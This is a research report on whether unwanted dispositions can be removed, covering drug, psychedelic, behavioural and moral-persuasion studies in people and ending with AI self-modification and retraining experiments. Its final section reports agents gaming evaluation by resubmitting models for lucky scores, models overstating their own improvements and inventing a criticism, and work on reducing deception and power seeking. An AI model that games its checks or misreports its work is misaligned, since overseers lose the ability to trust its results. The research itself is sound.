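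A typical experiment takes three days. On the first day, volunteers learn that two signals lead to an electric shock and a third does not. On the second, researchers briefly show them one of the two signals that led to a shock, as a reminder, and give them propranolol or a placebo. On the third, the researchers measure how strongly each signal makes the volunteers startle. If the drug works, volunteers should no longer react fearfully to the signal they saw on the second day, but should still fear the other one.

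Merel Kindt and colleagues reported this kind of success in 2009. In later experiments, the fear stayed away for up to a month and did not return after further shocks, which normally bring back an extinguished fear. The volunteers still knew which signal had led to the shock but no longer startled at it, which would be a precise form of erasure. In 2015, Marieke Soeter and Kindt extended the method to people with a spider phobia.

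Later experiments often failed, including several by Kindt's own group. Bos, Beckers and Kindt (2014), in *Noradrenergic Blockade of Memory Reconsolidation*, tested 44 people and found no reduction in fear. *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation* reports another failure, although the volunteers had not learned the fear very well. In *Modification of Fear Memory by Pharmacological and Behavioural Interventions during Reconsolidation*, people reacted less to the fear signal they had been reminded of than to the other one, but comparison with the placebo group showed that the drug was not responsible.

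Kindt's group suspects that the reminder has to make the memory unstable, and that it does this only if it includes some surprise, such as an expected shock that doesn't come. Too much surprise may start ordinary extinction instead. Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (*Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, 2022) repeated one of the group's successful experiments with a single surprise and still found no effect. They warn, however, that problems with the data make the result hard to interpret.

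The theory may be right, but it is difficult to test. Researchers can't yet tell whether a reminder has made a memory unstable except by seeing whether the drug works, so they can blame any failure on the reminder.

Some studies have still found positive results. In *Propranolol-induced inhibition of unconditioned stimulus-reactivated fear memory prevents the return of fear*, researchers used the shock itself as the reminder and found that giving propranolol beforehand reduced fear and prevented its return. The study was well designed, with comparison groups that got the drug without a reminder or eight hours late, but each group had only 14 to 16 people. *Verbal manipulations of learning expectancy do not enhance reconsolidation* cites a trial by Alain Brunet and colleagues in which people who took propranolol after recalling a trauma had weaker physical reactions to a description of it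 a week later. The method may work under conditions that researchers can't yet reliably create, so these results are not good evidence that people can erase a fear when they choose to.

### One dose of psilocybin

In *Psilocybin or Nicotine Patch for Smoking Cessation*, Johnson, Naudé and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 82 people who wanted to quit smoking to receive either a single high dose of psilocybin or a standard course of nicotine patches. Both groups also had 13 weeks of cognitive behaviour therapy. Staff encouraged the psilocybin group to reflect on the role of smoking in their lives, and participants then spent most of a day lying on a couch with eyeshades and music.

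Six months later, 17 of the 42 people assigned to psilocybin (40 per cent) had not smoked since the first two weeks after their quit date, compared with 4 of the 40 assigned to patches (10 per cent). Breath and urine tests supported their reports. The shares who had not smoked in the past week were 52 and 25 per cent. Participants had already failed to quit a median of six times, so the psilocybin group's success rate is impressive, even though most of the group did not achieve lasting abstinence.

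The size of the advantage is uncertain. The odds of lasting abstinence were about six times as high with psilocybin as with patches, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2 to 23. Participants also knew which treatment they had received. Those who volunteered for a psychedelic trial and got patches may have been disappointed and tried less hard, especially since they could have psilocybin after the six-month check. The psilocybin group also spent about 30 hours with staff, compared with 17 for the patch group. Nearly two thirds of all participants had used psychedelics before.

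A placebo would not easily solve the problem, because people can tell whether they have taken a psychedelic. Johnson and colleagues cite a double-blind trial of psilocybin for alcohol dependence, by Michael Bogenschutz and colleagues, in which about 95 per cent of participants guessed correctly. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Investigating the Efficacy of Various Psychedelic Drugs* reports that drinkers in that trial benefited for up to 36 weeks.

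Small early studies gave higher figures. *Therapeutic effect of psilocybin in addiction* describes one, without a control group, in which 15 smokers took up to three doses. Twelve were abstinent after six months, ten after a year and nine after an average of two and a half years.

If the benefit is real, it continues long after the drug has left the body, unlike the benefits of semaglutide and electrodes. Psilocybin doesn't act directly on the receptors that respond to nicotine. Johnson and colleagues suggest that it changes how people see themselves. If so, it may be more like a powerful experience than a repair of the brain. Someone who stops thinking of herself as a smoker might still want a cigarette with her coffee but find it easier to say no. The published results can't show whether this happened, because the researchers gave their craving questionnaire only at the start.

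### What lasts, and how precise it is

The best candidates for erasure are cases of brain injury. A stroke may leave the learned link between coffee and cigarettes in memory but destroy something the brain needs to produce an urge. This would still be erasure, because coffee would no longer make the patient want a cigarette.

Brain stimulation is usually closer to override than to removal. Unlike Bilal's chewing gum, it takes no effort, so it keeps working when the person is tired or grieving, but it stops when the battery runs out. Semaglutide may work the same way, but only a trial that follows people after their last injection can show this.

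None of the dependable methods is precise. Semaglutide and electrodes act on systems that many tendencies share, so they also change a person's weight, mood or confidence. Only propranolol is meant to change one memory and leave the rest alone, and its results have replicated least well. Greater precision might not be enough either, because the injuries that ended smoking were scattered across the brain. This suggests that the urge depends on a network, not a single area that a surgeon could remove.

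## Does recognising a disposition as unwanted lead to its removal?

Recognising a disposition as unwanted makes people more likely to try to remove it, but among those who try, how strongly they want to remove it is a poor predictor of who succeeds. A stroke can end a smoker's addiction whether or not she wants to quit, but usually she has to notice the tendency, decide she would be better off without it, and act on that decision. Some people instead stop rejecting the disposition, and sometimes they are right to do so.

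### The steps from noticing to lasting change

In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out what people need to correct an unwanted influence on their judgement. Suppose Grace, a teacher, gives higher marks to essays in neat handwriting. She has to be aware that handwriting affects her marks and be motivated to correct this. She also has to know the direction and size of the error, and be able to adjust for it. If she doesn't know the size, she might take two marks off every neat essay when the bias adds five, or take off ten and penalise students for writing neatly.

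Warning people about a bias has mixed results. In a paper quoted by Econlib (2010), Wilson and Brekke say that awareness eliminated the unwanted influence in some studies, while in others people adjusted too little.

Even if Grace adjusts perfectly, she will still find neat essays more impressive. Wilson and Brekke's conditions are for correcting a response, so meeting them produces override. If she asked for typed essays, that would be avoidance. To get rid of the tendency itself, she would need a method that changes how she reacts to handwriting, and the change would have to last. The chance of getting that far is a product of five numbers:

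noticed × judged unwanted × attempted × method works × result lasts

Each number is the share of people who complete that step out of those who completed the previous ones. As an invented example, suppose 90 per cent of people with some tendency notice it, and 80 per cent of those judge it unwanted. Half of those try to remove it, the method works for 30 per cent of those who try, and the change lasts for half of the people it works for. Multiplying these gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.054, so about one person in twenty with the tendency removes it permanently.

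Recognition covers the first two steps. In this example, someone who has completed them has a 7.5 per cent chance of removing the disposition (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5). Perfect self-knowledge would therefore raise the overall chance from 5.4 per cent to at most 7.5 per cent, whereas a method that worked twice as often would raise it to 10.8 per cent.

The calculation allows each person only one attempt, but repeated attempts improve the overall chance of success, as they do for smokers trying to quit. It also leaves out people who lose a tendency without trying and people who stop minding it.

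### Noticing a bias in oneself

People know when they crave cigarettes or fear spiders, but they can much more easily miss their own biases. *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) reports surveys in which people rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates in a seminar or other travellers at an airport. Most members of a group can't be less biased than its typical member, so some of these people must have been wrong, although the surveys don't show which ones.

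Describing the bias to people did not remove it. In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves as better than average read how a bias could have affected their ratings, and still insisted the ratings were accurate and objective. In another, people thought a peer's self-serving explanations were biased, but not their own equally self-serving ones.

Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, gives two main reasons for the blind spot besides the wish to think well of oneself. First, people check for bias by examining their own thoughts, but biases mostly operate unnoticed. Grace would remember thinking about the quality of each essay, find no thoughts about handwriting, and conclude that she had been fair. Second, people assume that they see things as they are, so they suspect anyone who disagrees of being biased. Grace could learn more by having a colleague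 mark typed copies of the same essays and comparing the results.

The first step is therefore nearly certain for an addiction or a phobia, but much less certain for a bias. Someone can understand a bias well and disapprove of it without recognising that she has it.

### From intention to action

A person who notices a tendency and rejects it still has to act. Psychologists call a decision to act an intention. To find out how much intentions matter, they randomly assign some people to a treatment that strengthens an intention, such as a talk on the benefits of exercise, and then compare what the treated and untreated groups do. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 such experiments in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006). Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, set their result beside two later analyses. The changes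 are effect sizes:

| Analysis | Topic | Experiments | Change in intention | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran, 2006 | Various | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Rhodes and Dickau, 2012 | Exercise | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott and colleagues, 2016 | Exercise and healthy eating | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

If the results follow a bell curve, about 75 per cent of the treated people in Webb and Sheeran's analysis had a stronger intention to change than the average untreated person, but only about 64 per cent changed their behaviour more than the average untreated person did.

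Even that may overstate the effect of intentions. Webb and Sheeran also looked at 15 experiments in which the treatment hardly changed intentions (0.07), and behaviour still changed by 0.20. A treatment can evidently change behaviour in other ways, perhaps by making people more confident. But across the experiments, treatments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more (a correlation of 0.57), so intentions probably have some effect.

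Researchers have also measured people's existing intentions and checked later what they did. Across 465 studies, the average correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.42. It was only 0.22 in the studies that allowed for past behaviour, because someone who already runs every week will usually both intend to run and do it. At that level, intentions account for about 5 per cent of the differences between people that their past behaviour leaves unexplained.

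The reason for wanting to change also matters. Conner and Norman distinguish thinking that a behaviour is harmful or beneficial from finding it unpleasant or pleasant. When researchers considered both attitudes together, only the second predicted whether people would change. This helps explain why recognising a disposition as unwanted often has so little effect. A smoker who thinks cigarettes are bad for her has the attitude that is the weaker predictor of change, and she may still enjoy smoking.

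Intentions also predict behaviour better when they are stable. In one study, the correlation between intentions and later behaviour was 0.60 among people whose intentions were stable and 0.27 among people whose intentions varied. For example, someone may firmly reject her drinking on Sunday morning but be doubtful about stopping by Friday evening, when she drinks.

Most of these studies asked people to do something, such as exercise, rather than to stop doing something. Stopping seems harder. In a meta-analysis of 87 treatments that changed people's attitudes, those meant to increase a behaviour had larger effects than those meant to reduce one. So the gap between intending to lose an unwanted tendency and losing it is probably wider than the table suggests, especially since a person can stop doing something and still be inclined to do it.

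### Does wanting it more help?

*Predictors of attempts to stop smoking and their success* (2011), a systematic review by Eleni Vangeli and colleagues, covers eight studies that followed smokers in the general population. Smokers were more likely to try to stop if they were more motivated or had tried before. Among those who tried, only the level of dependence consistently predicted success.

*Predictors of successful and unsuccessful quit attempts among smokers motivated to quit* (2014) similarly found that, among Dutch smokers, the intention to quit predicted attempts but not their success. The main predictor of success was self-efficacy, a person's confidence that she can do what she plans. Confidence may help people keep going, but a lightly addicted smoker also has good reason to be confident, so the result doesn't show that raising confidence would help.

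These studies may plausibly mean that rejecting a habit strongly enough makes someone try to quit, and that the outcome then depends on how strong the habit is. But motivation could also help attempts succeed, with the benefit hidden by differences in which smokers choose to try. Suppose that smokers try to quit only if their motivation, on a scale from 0 to 10, is higher than their dependence on the same scale. A smoker with a motivation of 3 will try only if her dependence is below 3, which makes quitting fairly easy. A smoker with a motivation of 9 might try with a dependence of 8. Among those who try, the most motivated smokers are then also the most dependent on average, and their greater dependence could cancel out the benefit of their motivation.

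Motivation can also change between the survey and the attempt. A smoker who said in January that she badly wanted to quit may not feel that way when she craves a cigarette in June. The studies are therefore good evidence that a strong wish to quit at one time does not reliably predict success, but weaker evidence that staying motivated makes no difference.

### What ethics professors eat

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have tested whether professional ethicists behave better than other people. They surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects, all in the US, asking about their moral views and, later in the same survey, about their behaviour. In *The Behavior of Ethicists* (2014), they report that the groups disagreed sharply about the morality of regularly eating the meat of mammals, such as beef or pork, but differed much less in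 what they ate.

Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published their results in 2019. The last column gives their figures, as reported by Sneddon (2020):

| | US: thinks regularly eating meat is bad | US: ate meat at last evening meal | German-speaking countries: ate meat at last meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% | 24% |
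| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% | 40% |
| Other professors | 19% | 45% | 39% |

The American figures suggest, but don't prove, that some ethicists who condemned eating meat had eaten it that evening. The 37 per cent of ethicists who had eaten meat could all have come from the 40 per cent who saw nothing wrong with it, but that would be surprising. Suppose that nobody who condemned eating meat had eaten any. Among professors in other subjects, the 45 per cent who had eaten meat would then all belong to the 81 per cent who did not condemn it, so about 56 per cent of that group would have eaten meat. If the ethicists who did not condemn it ate meat at the same rate, only 22 per cent of all ethicists (0.40 × 0.56) would have eaten it. The actual figure is 15 percentage points higher, which is too large a difference to put down to chance.

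Some ethicists had probably acted on their views. Twenty-seven per cent said they ate no meat from mammals in a typical week, compared with 20 per cent of other philosophers and 14 per cent of other professors. But more than twice as many ethicists condemned eating such meat regularly as said they ate none.

Schwitzgebel and Rust also looked at other behaviour, including whether ethicists voted, answered emails from students, returned library books and paid their conference fees. They combined 17 measures, giving each the same weight. Ethicists broke the relevant norm 30.1 per cent of the time and other philosophers 31.0 per cent. The correlation between what individuals thought and what they did was also similarly weak for ethicists (0.20), other philosophers (0.24) and other professors (0.16).

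The German-speaking ethicists were no better behaved than their colleagues on most issues either, but they did eat less meat. Hou, Ding and Yu (2022), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, surveyed 368 professors in mainland China and again found few differences. Ethicists ate meat at 5.2 meals a week, compared with 6.6 for professors outside philosophy. Hardly anyone in any group thought eating meat was wrong, so moral condemnation can't explain much of that difference. Only about 8 per cent of the professors contacted in China replied, and ethicists were much more likely to reply than the others.

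None of these studies randomly assigned anyone to study ethics. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, came much closer. They divided 1,332 students in large philosophy courses into two groups. One group read an article against eating meat and discussed it in a 50-minute class, and the other did the same with an article on giving to charity. The students could also watch a video on their topic. The researchers then obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students.

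Before the class, 52 per cent of the larger purchases in both groups contained meat. Afterwards the share fell to 45 per cent in the group that had discussed meat and stayed at 52 per cent in the other. In a later questionnaire, 43 per cent of the group that had discussed meat agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the other group. The fall in meat purchases contradicted Schwitzgebel's prediction that the class would have no detectable effect on what students bought.

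Something other than the arguments may have changed their behaviour. All the teaching assistants who led the discussions on meat were vegetarians, some told their students so, and the video showed footage of factory farms. The researchers also could not fully randomise who joined which group. Still, receipts are much better evidence than self-reports, and they suggest that a change of mind can affect behaviour quickly when the alternative is easy. A student who decides against beef can order the pasta without losing her taste for beef, and the receipts can't show whether she lost it.

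### Did they really reject it?

The professors who ate meat may not really have rejected it. Hou and colleagues quote the Ming-dynasty philosopher Wang Shouren, who held that someone who knows the truth but doesn't practise it does not know it at all. On this view, an ethicist who calls meat-eating bad but still eats meat has stated a belief without really holding it.

The objection is partly right about the professors. They rated how morally bad it is to eat meat, not whether they wanted to lose their appetite for it. An ethicist could think that eating meat is slightly wrong, like driving a short distance instead of walking, and still be glad that he enjoys it. He would be criticising his conduct morally, but his liking for meat would not be unendorsed in the sense used here.

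Wang's view may explain the ethicists' case, but as a general rule it makes the question pointless. If we count a rejection as real only when the behaviour stops, then every real rejection succeeds by definition. We need evidence of rejection that doesn't depend on the outcome. The smokers in the psilocybin trial had already failed to quit a median of six times, and some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have let surgeons put electrodes in their brains. Both groups clearly minded their tendencies, so a lack of real rejection can't explain why the smokers had kept smoking.

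### When the rejection is the mistake

In the cases so far, people kept rejecting the disposition while they tried to change it. The conflict can also end when a person stops rejecting the disposition, and the clearest examples come from people who tried to change their sexual orientation.

Being gay, lesbian or bisexual is not a defect. The American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1973, and Herek describes the claim that it is a disease as discredited in *The APA Resolution on Appropriate Therapeutic Responses to Sexual Orientation*. Many people rejected their orientation because their religion and the people around them condemned it. The American Psychological Association's *Resolution on Appropriate Affirmative Responses* (2009) notes that most participants in recent studies of attempts to change orientation were white men who said religion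 was extremely important to them.

*Appropriate Therapeutic Responses to Sexual Orientation* (2009), a review of the research by an American Psychological Association task force, concluded that attempts to change a person's orientation are unlikely to succeed and involve some risk of harm. The best older studies had found that lasting change was uncommon. Recent studies were too weak to show whether newer methods worked, according to a passage quoted by Box Turtle Bulletin (2009).

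The task force did find that some people had learned to ignore their attractions or not act on them, which is override rather than removal. The American Psychological Association's press release, *Insufficient Evidence that Sexual Orientation Change* (2009), adds that the studies did not show how long this lasted or how it affected people's long-term mental health. The report also distinguishes orientation from orientation identity, which is how people describe and understand themselves. A man who stops calling himself gay, for example, may be as attracted to men as before. Religion News Service reported that some participants had changed their orientation identity, though their orientation was unlikely to change.

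In the largest survey on the subject, published in 2015, John Dehlin and colleagues questioned 1,612 people who were attracted to their own sex and who belonged, or had once belonged, to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. At least 73 per cent of the men and 43 per cent of the women had tried to change their orientation, usually by several methods and for years. People who had been more orthodox when young were more likely to have tried, and so were men with less supportive families and communities. This is further evidence that people's rejection of their orientation came largely from outside themselves.

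More participants had tried prayer, fasting and strict religious observance than therapy. Dehlin told The Salt Lake Tribune that no participant had eliminated same-sex attraction. Some reported other changes, which Bradshaw and Dehlin explain in *Survey Says* were often a new identity or a way of living with the attraction, not a reversal of it.

A separate analysis of those who had been in therapy, *Sexual Orientation Change Efforts Through Psychotherapy for LGBQ Individuals*, found that fewer than 4 per cent reported any change in their core attractions. Forty-two per cent said therapy aimed at change had not been effective at all, and 37 per cent said it had harmed them moderately or severely. Later studies have linked such efforts to poorer mental health among both young people and adults. People who seek to change may already be more distressed, so the link alone doesn't prove that the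 efforts caused the harm. But even a small risk of harm would outweigh the benefits of a treatment that rarely or never works.

The participants were volunteers, and people who were content with their attempts to change may have been less likely to join. The best-known study in favour of change had the opposite problem, because it included only people who said they had changed, many of them recruited through religious ministries and therapists who promoted change. The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer, who had helped to remove homosexuality from the list of mental disorders, interviewed the 200 participants by telephone and published the results in 2003. He concluded that some highly motivated people could change their orientation. In 2012 he withdrew that conclusion because he'd had no way of knowing whether the participants' accounts were true, and he apologised to gay people who had wasted time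 and energy on therapy to change their orientation.

Few groups have rejected a disposition so strongly or worked so long to remove it, and almost none of them succeeded. What more often changed was their relationship with the religion that condemned them. *Navigating Sexual and Religious Identity Conflict* (2015) sorted 1,493 people by how they had dealt with the conflict:

| How they dealt with the conflict | Share |
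|---|---|
| Rejected their religious identity | 53% |
| Kept their religious and sexual identities separate | 37.2% |
| Rejected a lesbian, gay or bisexual identity | 5.5% |
| Brought the two identities together | 4.4% |

Leaving a religion removes a major reason for disapproving of one's orientation, although it does not necessarily lead to approval. For these people, the judgement needed to change, rather than the orientation. Keeping the same orientation is no more a failure than a left-handed child staying left-handed.

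### Accepting an urge and making excuses for it

Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), which the psychologist Steven Hayes and colleagues developed from the 1980s onwards, aims for a kind of acceptance of unwanted thoughts and urges rather than their removal. The therapist teaches the patient to notice them, let them be there without fighting them, and act on his values anyway. If Bilal, who still wants a cigarette after every meal, tried ACT, he would learn to watch the craving come and go without reaching for gum.

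Unlike Dev, who stopped holding his smoking against himself, Bilal would accept the craving but still reject smoking. In this report's terms, he would be accepting one part of the disposition and overriding the rest. The approach seems to help at least some people. In 2020 Jonathan Bricker and colleagues reported a trial of two phone apps with 2,415 smokers. After a year, 28 per cent of those who had used an app based on ACT said they had not smoked in the past 30 days, compared with 21 per cent of those who had used an app based on standard US advice. The ACT app may have helped because people could count themselves as quitting while they still had cravings. But the two apps differed in other ways, and nobody checked the reports with a breath test.

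Smokers' judgements can also shift to suit their behaviour. In a study reported in 2013, Omid Fotuhi and colleagues followed smokers in Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia. After people quit, they held some beliefs less strongly, including that smoking helps people to relax and that the medical evidence against it is exaggerated. These beliefs tended to return if they started smoking again.

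Few people learn new facts about lung cancer in the week they relapse, so smoking was probably influencing their beliefs about smoking. People may hold these beliefs partly to avoid the discomfort of doing something they think is bad for them. Schwitzgebel and Rust consider a similar possibility, which they call the rationalisation view, that ethicists adjust their moral attitudes to fit what they already do. But such beliefs usually don't remove the wish to quit, since about two thirds of American smokers still say they want to.

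A changed judgement can therefore be a correction or an excuse. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the person would take a free and harmless pill that removed the tendency. A woman who has come to accept that she is a lesbian would probably refuse it. A smoker who says he has accepted his smoking, but would take the pill, has only given up on quitting. The answer shows only what people want, and they may be wrong to want it. Many of the people in Dehlin's survey would presumably have taken such a pill in their most religious years.

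### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Recognising a disposition as unwanted is not enough to remove it, and it isn't necessary either, because many dispositions fade without any attempt to remove them. Most children who are afraid of the dark grow out of it. People tend to become calmer as they age, whether or not they ever minded being anxious, and some habits weaken once the person no longer encounters what triggers them. The drinkers in the first semaglutide trial lost some of their craving, although none was trying to cut down.

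Fading also makes recognition look more effective than it is. A woman who decides at 25 that she is too anxious and works on it for ten years will probably be calmer at 35, but so will many of her friends who did nothing. To measure the effect of her decision, we would need to compare her with people who were equally anxious but did not mind it. Comparing people who reject a disposition with people who don't can also make recognition look less effective than it is, because people are more likely to notice and reject a severe problem than a mild one. For example, the heaviest drinkers may realise sooner than lighter drinkers that they drink too much, but take longer to stop.

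Recognising a disposition as unwanted can even make it harder to remove. People with OCD often prolong their intrusive thoughts by fighting them, and someone who cared less about the thoughts might have fewer of them.

Experiments that change people's judgement avoid most of these problems, and their results depend on the kind of disposition. After one class on the ethics of eating meat, students bought less meat. Appeals to egalitarian values mostly failed to lower implicit bias scores, even for a few minutes. Students can choose what to buy for lunch but not how quickly they associate a face with a word. Recognition seems to work best on dispositions that act through deliberate choices, and worst on cravings, fears and associations that arise before any decision.

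## Can present AI systems remove dispositions from themselves or from other models?

AI models can already weaken unwanted dispositions in other models by retraining them. There is much less evidence that a model can remove a disposition from itself, and the main experiments did not test whether a model would do this because it rejected the disposition.

These experiments are about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model's response depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and on the text it receives. That text usually begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user doesn't see. New instructions don't change the weights, so the old disposition can return as soon as the instructions are removed. Further training, called fine-tuning, does change the weights.

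A model can have a disposition whether or not it feels anything. The table lists three ways in which researchers have tried to change one, starting with the shallowest:

| Kind of change | Who chose the target | Who made the change | Did the model reject the disposition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a model to be unbiased | Researchers | Researchers | Nobody asked it |
| Letting a model rewrite its own instructions | The model | The model | It sometimes criticised its earlier instructions |
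| Using one model to retrain another | Researchers | The other model | Nobody asked it |

### Telling a model to be unbiased

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tested whether language models tend, as people do, to favour themselves and anything connected with them. In the main task, they gave a model a list of good and bad words, such as "love" and "war", and asked it to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each word. When used through their makers' websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured their own names in 87 to 98 per cent of their answers.

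The preference depended on the identity the prompt gave the model. When the researchers used GPT-4o through a programming interface, without telling it which model it was, it favoured GPT only about half the time. When they added one line identifying it as ChatGPT, it favoured GPT over Gemini in 94 per cent of its answers. When the line identified it as Gemini, the figure fell to 0.2 per cent.

Telling the models to be neutral and unbiased had almost no effect by comparison. Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference stayed the same, and GPT-4o's fell very slightly. Lehr and colleagues also had the two models rate job candidates, security software and medical chatbots, some of which were linked to the model. The models favoured the option linked to their assigned identity 65.6 per cent of the time. In the six versions of the task that the researchers repeated with the instruction to be neutral, the figure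 was 64.9 per cent.

One line could therefore redirect the preference to a rival, but asking for neutrality did not remove it. Appeals to egalitarian values were also ineffective against people's implicit bias. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may follow such instructions better.

Asking a model to check its own answer has worked better, at least in small models. In *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four models phrases describing a person by age, race, religion and nine other traits. The researchers first asked each model whether the description matched common expectations, then asked it to make sure its understanding was unbiased and did not rely on stereotypes.

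They also measured whether the models' internal numbers for the word "person" were closer to those for pleasant words or unpleasant ones. In an unbiased model, changing "white" to "black" in the description should make no difference. After they asked the models to reflect, the variation between descriptions fell by 73 to 88 per cent, depending on the model. This measure squares each difference, so the typical difference fell by only about half to two thirds.

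The visible answers often changed as well. One model, Qwen2.5, switched from biased options to neutral ones in 90 per cent of its responses. But in every model the bias grew for some social categories, so asking a model to reflect can make some prejudices worse even as the average improves. Where the bias does shrink, the request only overrides it. The weights have not changed, so a new conversation without the request starts from the same associations.

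### Rewriting one's own instructions

In these experiments, researchers decided what was wrong and wrote the remedy, but *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) left both to the model. Each run began with an empty system prompt. The model drafted a new prompt, held test conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft, and wrote down its assessment. It could then adopt the draft and start another round, or end the run by declaring that no further change would help. Most runs had a limit of 20 versions.

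Stroganov tested six models nine times each, for 54 runs. Each model had no goal in three runs, had to make itself happier in three, and had to make a better version of itself in the other three, deciding for itself what "better" meant.

| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop | Average number of versions | Drafts it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 2.8 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 3.0 | 68% |
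| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 12.6 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 13.7 | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 17.7 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 18.0 | 4% |

The choice of model made more difference than the goal, although models stopped more often when they had no goal (15 of 18 runs) than when they were trying to improve (7 of 18). Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 versions, and it still had not stopped. The average in the table counts that run as 20 versions.

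Most of GPT-4o's changes seem to have achieved nothing. Stroganov took questions that the models had used in their own tests and generated fresh answers with the old and new prompts. The same model then picked the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it, and a choice counted only if the model made it again with the answers in reverse order. GPT-4o made no consistent choice in any of its 20 comparisons, although its notes had described the changes as great advances. GPT-5.1 judged the answers from its new prompts worse in 8 of 18 comparisons and better in 3.

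Claude Opus did best, with better answers in 7 of 10 comparisons and a worse one in 1. But most of the successes of the two Claude models came from their first prompt, which competed against having no prompt at all. Their six later changes did no better than chance. Stopping early therefore seems sensible, but it doesn't show that these models had found a fault in themselves and removed it. (Claude also helped to write the paper, as Stroganov discloses.)

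One Gemini run comes closer to an attempt to get rid of something unwanted. Told to make itself happier, Gemini wrote itself a series of characters, each criticising the one before. It replaced the Weaver with the Gardener on the grounds that a tapestry is dead and does not grow, and later replaced the Gardener because gardening seemed to involve a burden of responsibility. Yet Gemini kept returning to characters it had criticised. The Gardener appeared in versions 5, 11, 15 and 20, and the Weaver in versions 10, 14 and 19. However, these were roles described in a prompt, and a role is much easier to pick up again than an old craving.

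A model can also be wrong about what needs changing. In one test conversation, a copy of Claude Opus complained that its prompt used the word "sycophancy" several times. The prompt did not contain the word, and when the tester pointed this out, the copy admitted that it had made up the criticism. A model that misdescribes a text it has just read may also misdescribe its own tendencies, as people do with their biases.

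The values the models wrote into their prompts were fairly stable. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in more than half of every model's runs, usually from the first version. But in 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point dropped all its words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. Claude Sonnet once cut a prompt from 269 words to eight, removing its words for helpfulness and uncertainty.

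This stability is weak evidence that an AI system's values would survive real self-modification, because the same unchanged weights wrote every version. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values directly, without any rewriting, and each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than any other model's. The models were probably restating values they already professed. Stroganov did not measure whether the prompts affected behavior, such as whether a prompt that praised honesty made a model more honest.

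### Retraining another model

AI agents, models that can use tools and carry out long tasks, have been more successful at changing the weights of other models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce, including deception, social bias, power seeking and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and retrained much smaller models, with about 2 to 7 billion weights.

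Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and trained the small model for about half an hour. A separate program then tested the result. The agents saw their scores but not the test questions, and the rules barred them from training the small model on a stronger model's answers.

The score was the fraction of the possible improvement that the training achieved. If a model behaved well on 40 per cent of the questions before training and 70 per cent afterwards, it gained 30 of a possible 60 percentage points and scored 0.5. The agents had to improve the model's results on three to five tests at once, and a method scored zero overall if any one result did not improve. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

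For all ten failures, the agents' best method also improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they nearly always helped in longer conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour. These results make it unlikely that the small models had merely learned to pass particular tests. When the agents worked with only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others, much as people who lose a fear in one place may still feel it elsewhere.

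In two runs on sycophancy, the agents closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 human safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose a method for fixing one of the failures. On all seven failures for which the researchers proposed methods, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. The comparison favours the agents because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

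Some agents tried to exploit that luck. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, which they excluded from the results. In 26 of the 39, an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score. A system that controlled both its own training and its own tests could also mistake a lucky score for a real change, or keep retesting until it got one, and wrongly report that it had removed a disposition.

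In the experiment closest to self-modification, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model also made by Anthropic. Sonnet could not invent new training methods. It tried more than 50 sets of examples in about 60 hours. After training on the best set, which had around 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 per cent for good behaviour. The released version, which had been through Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent.

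That is impressive for so few examples, but the researchers reported the same score that Sonnet was working to raise, which may make the result look better than it is. Two of the three researchers also have ties to Anthropic. Most importantly, Sonnet was changing another model, and people had told it which ten failures to reduce. The experiment therefore shows that a model can carry out such a change, but not that it would identify a fault of its own and want to remove it.

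### Is the old disposition still there?

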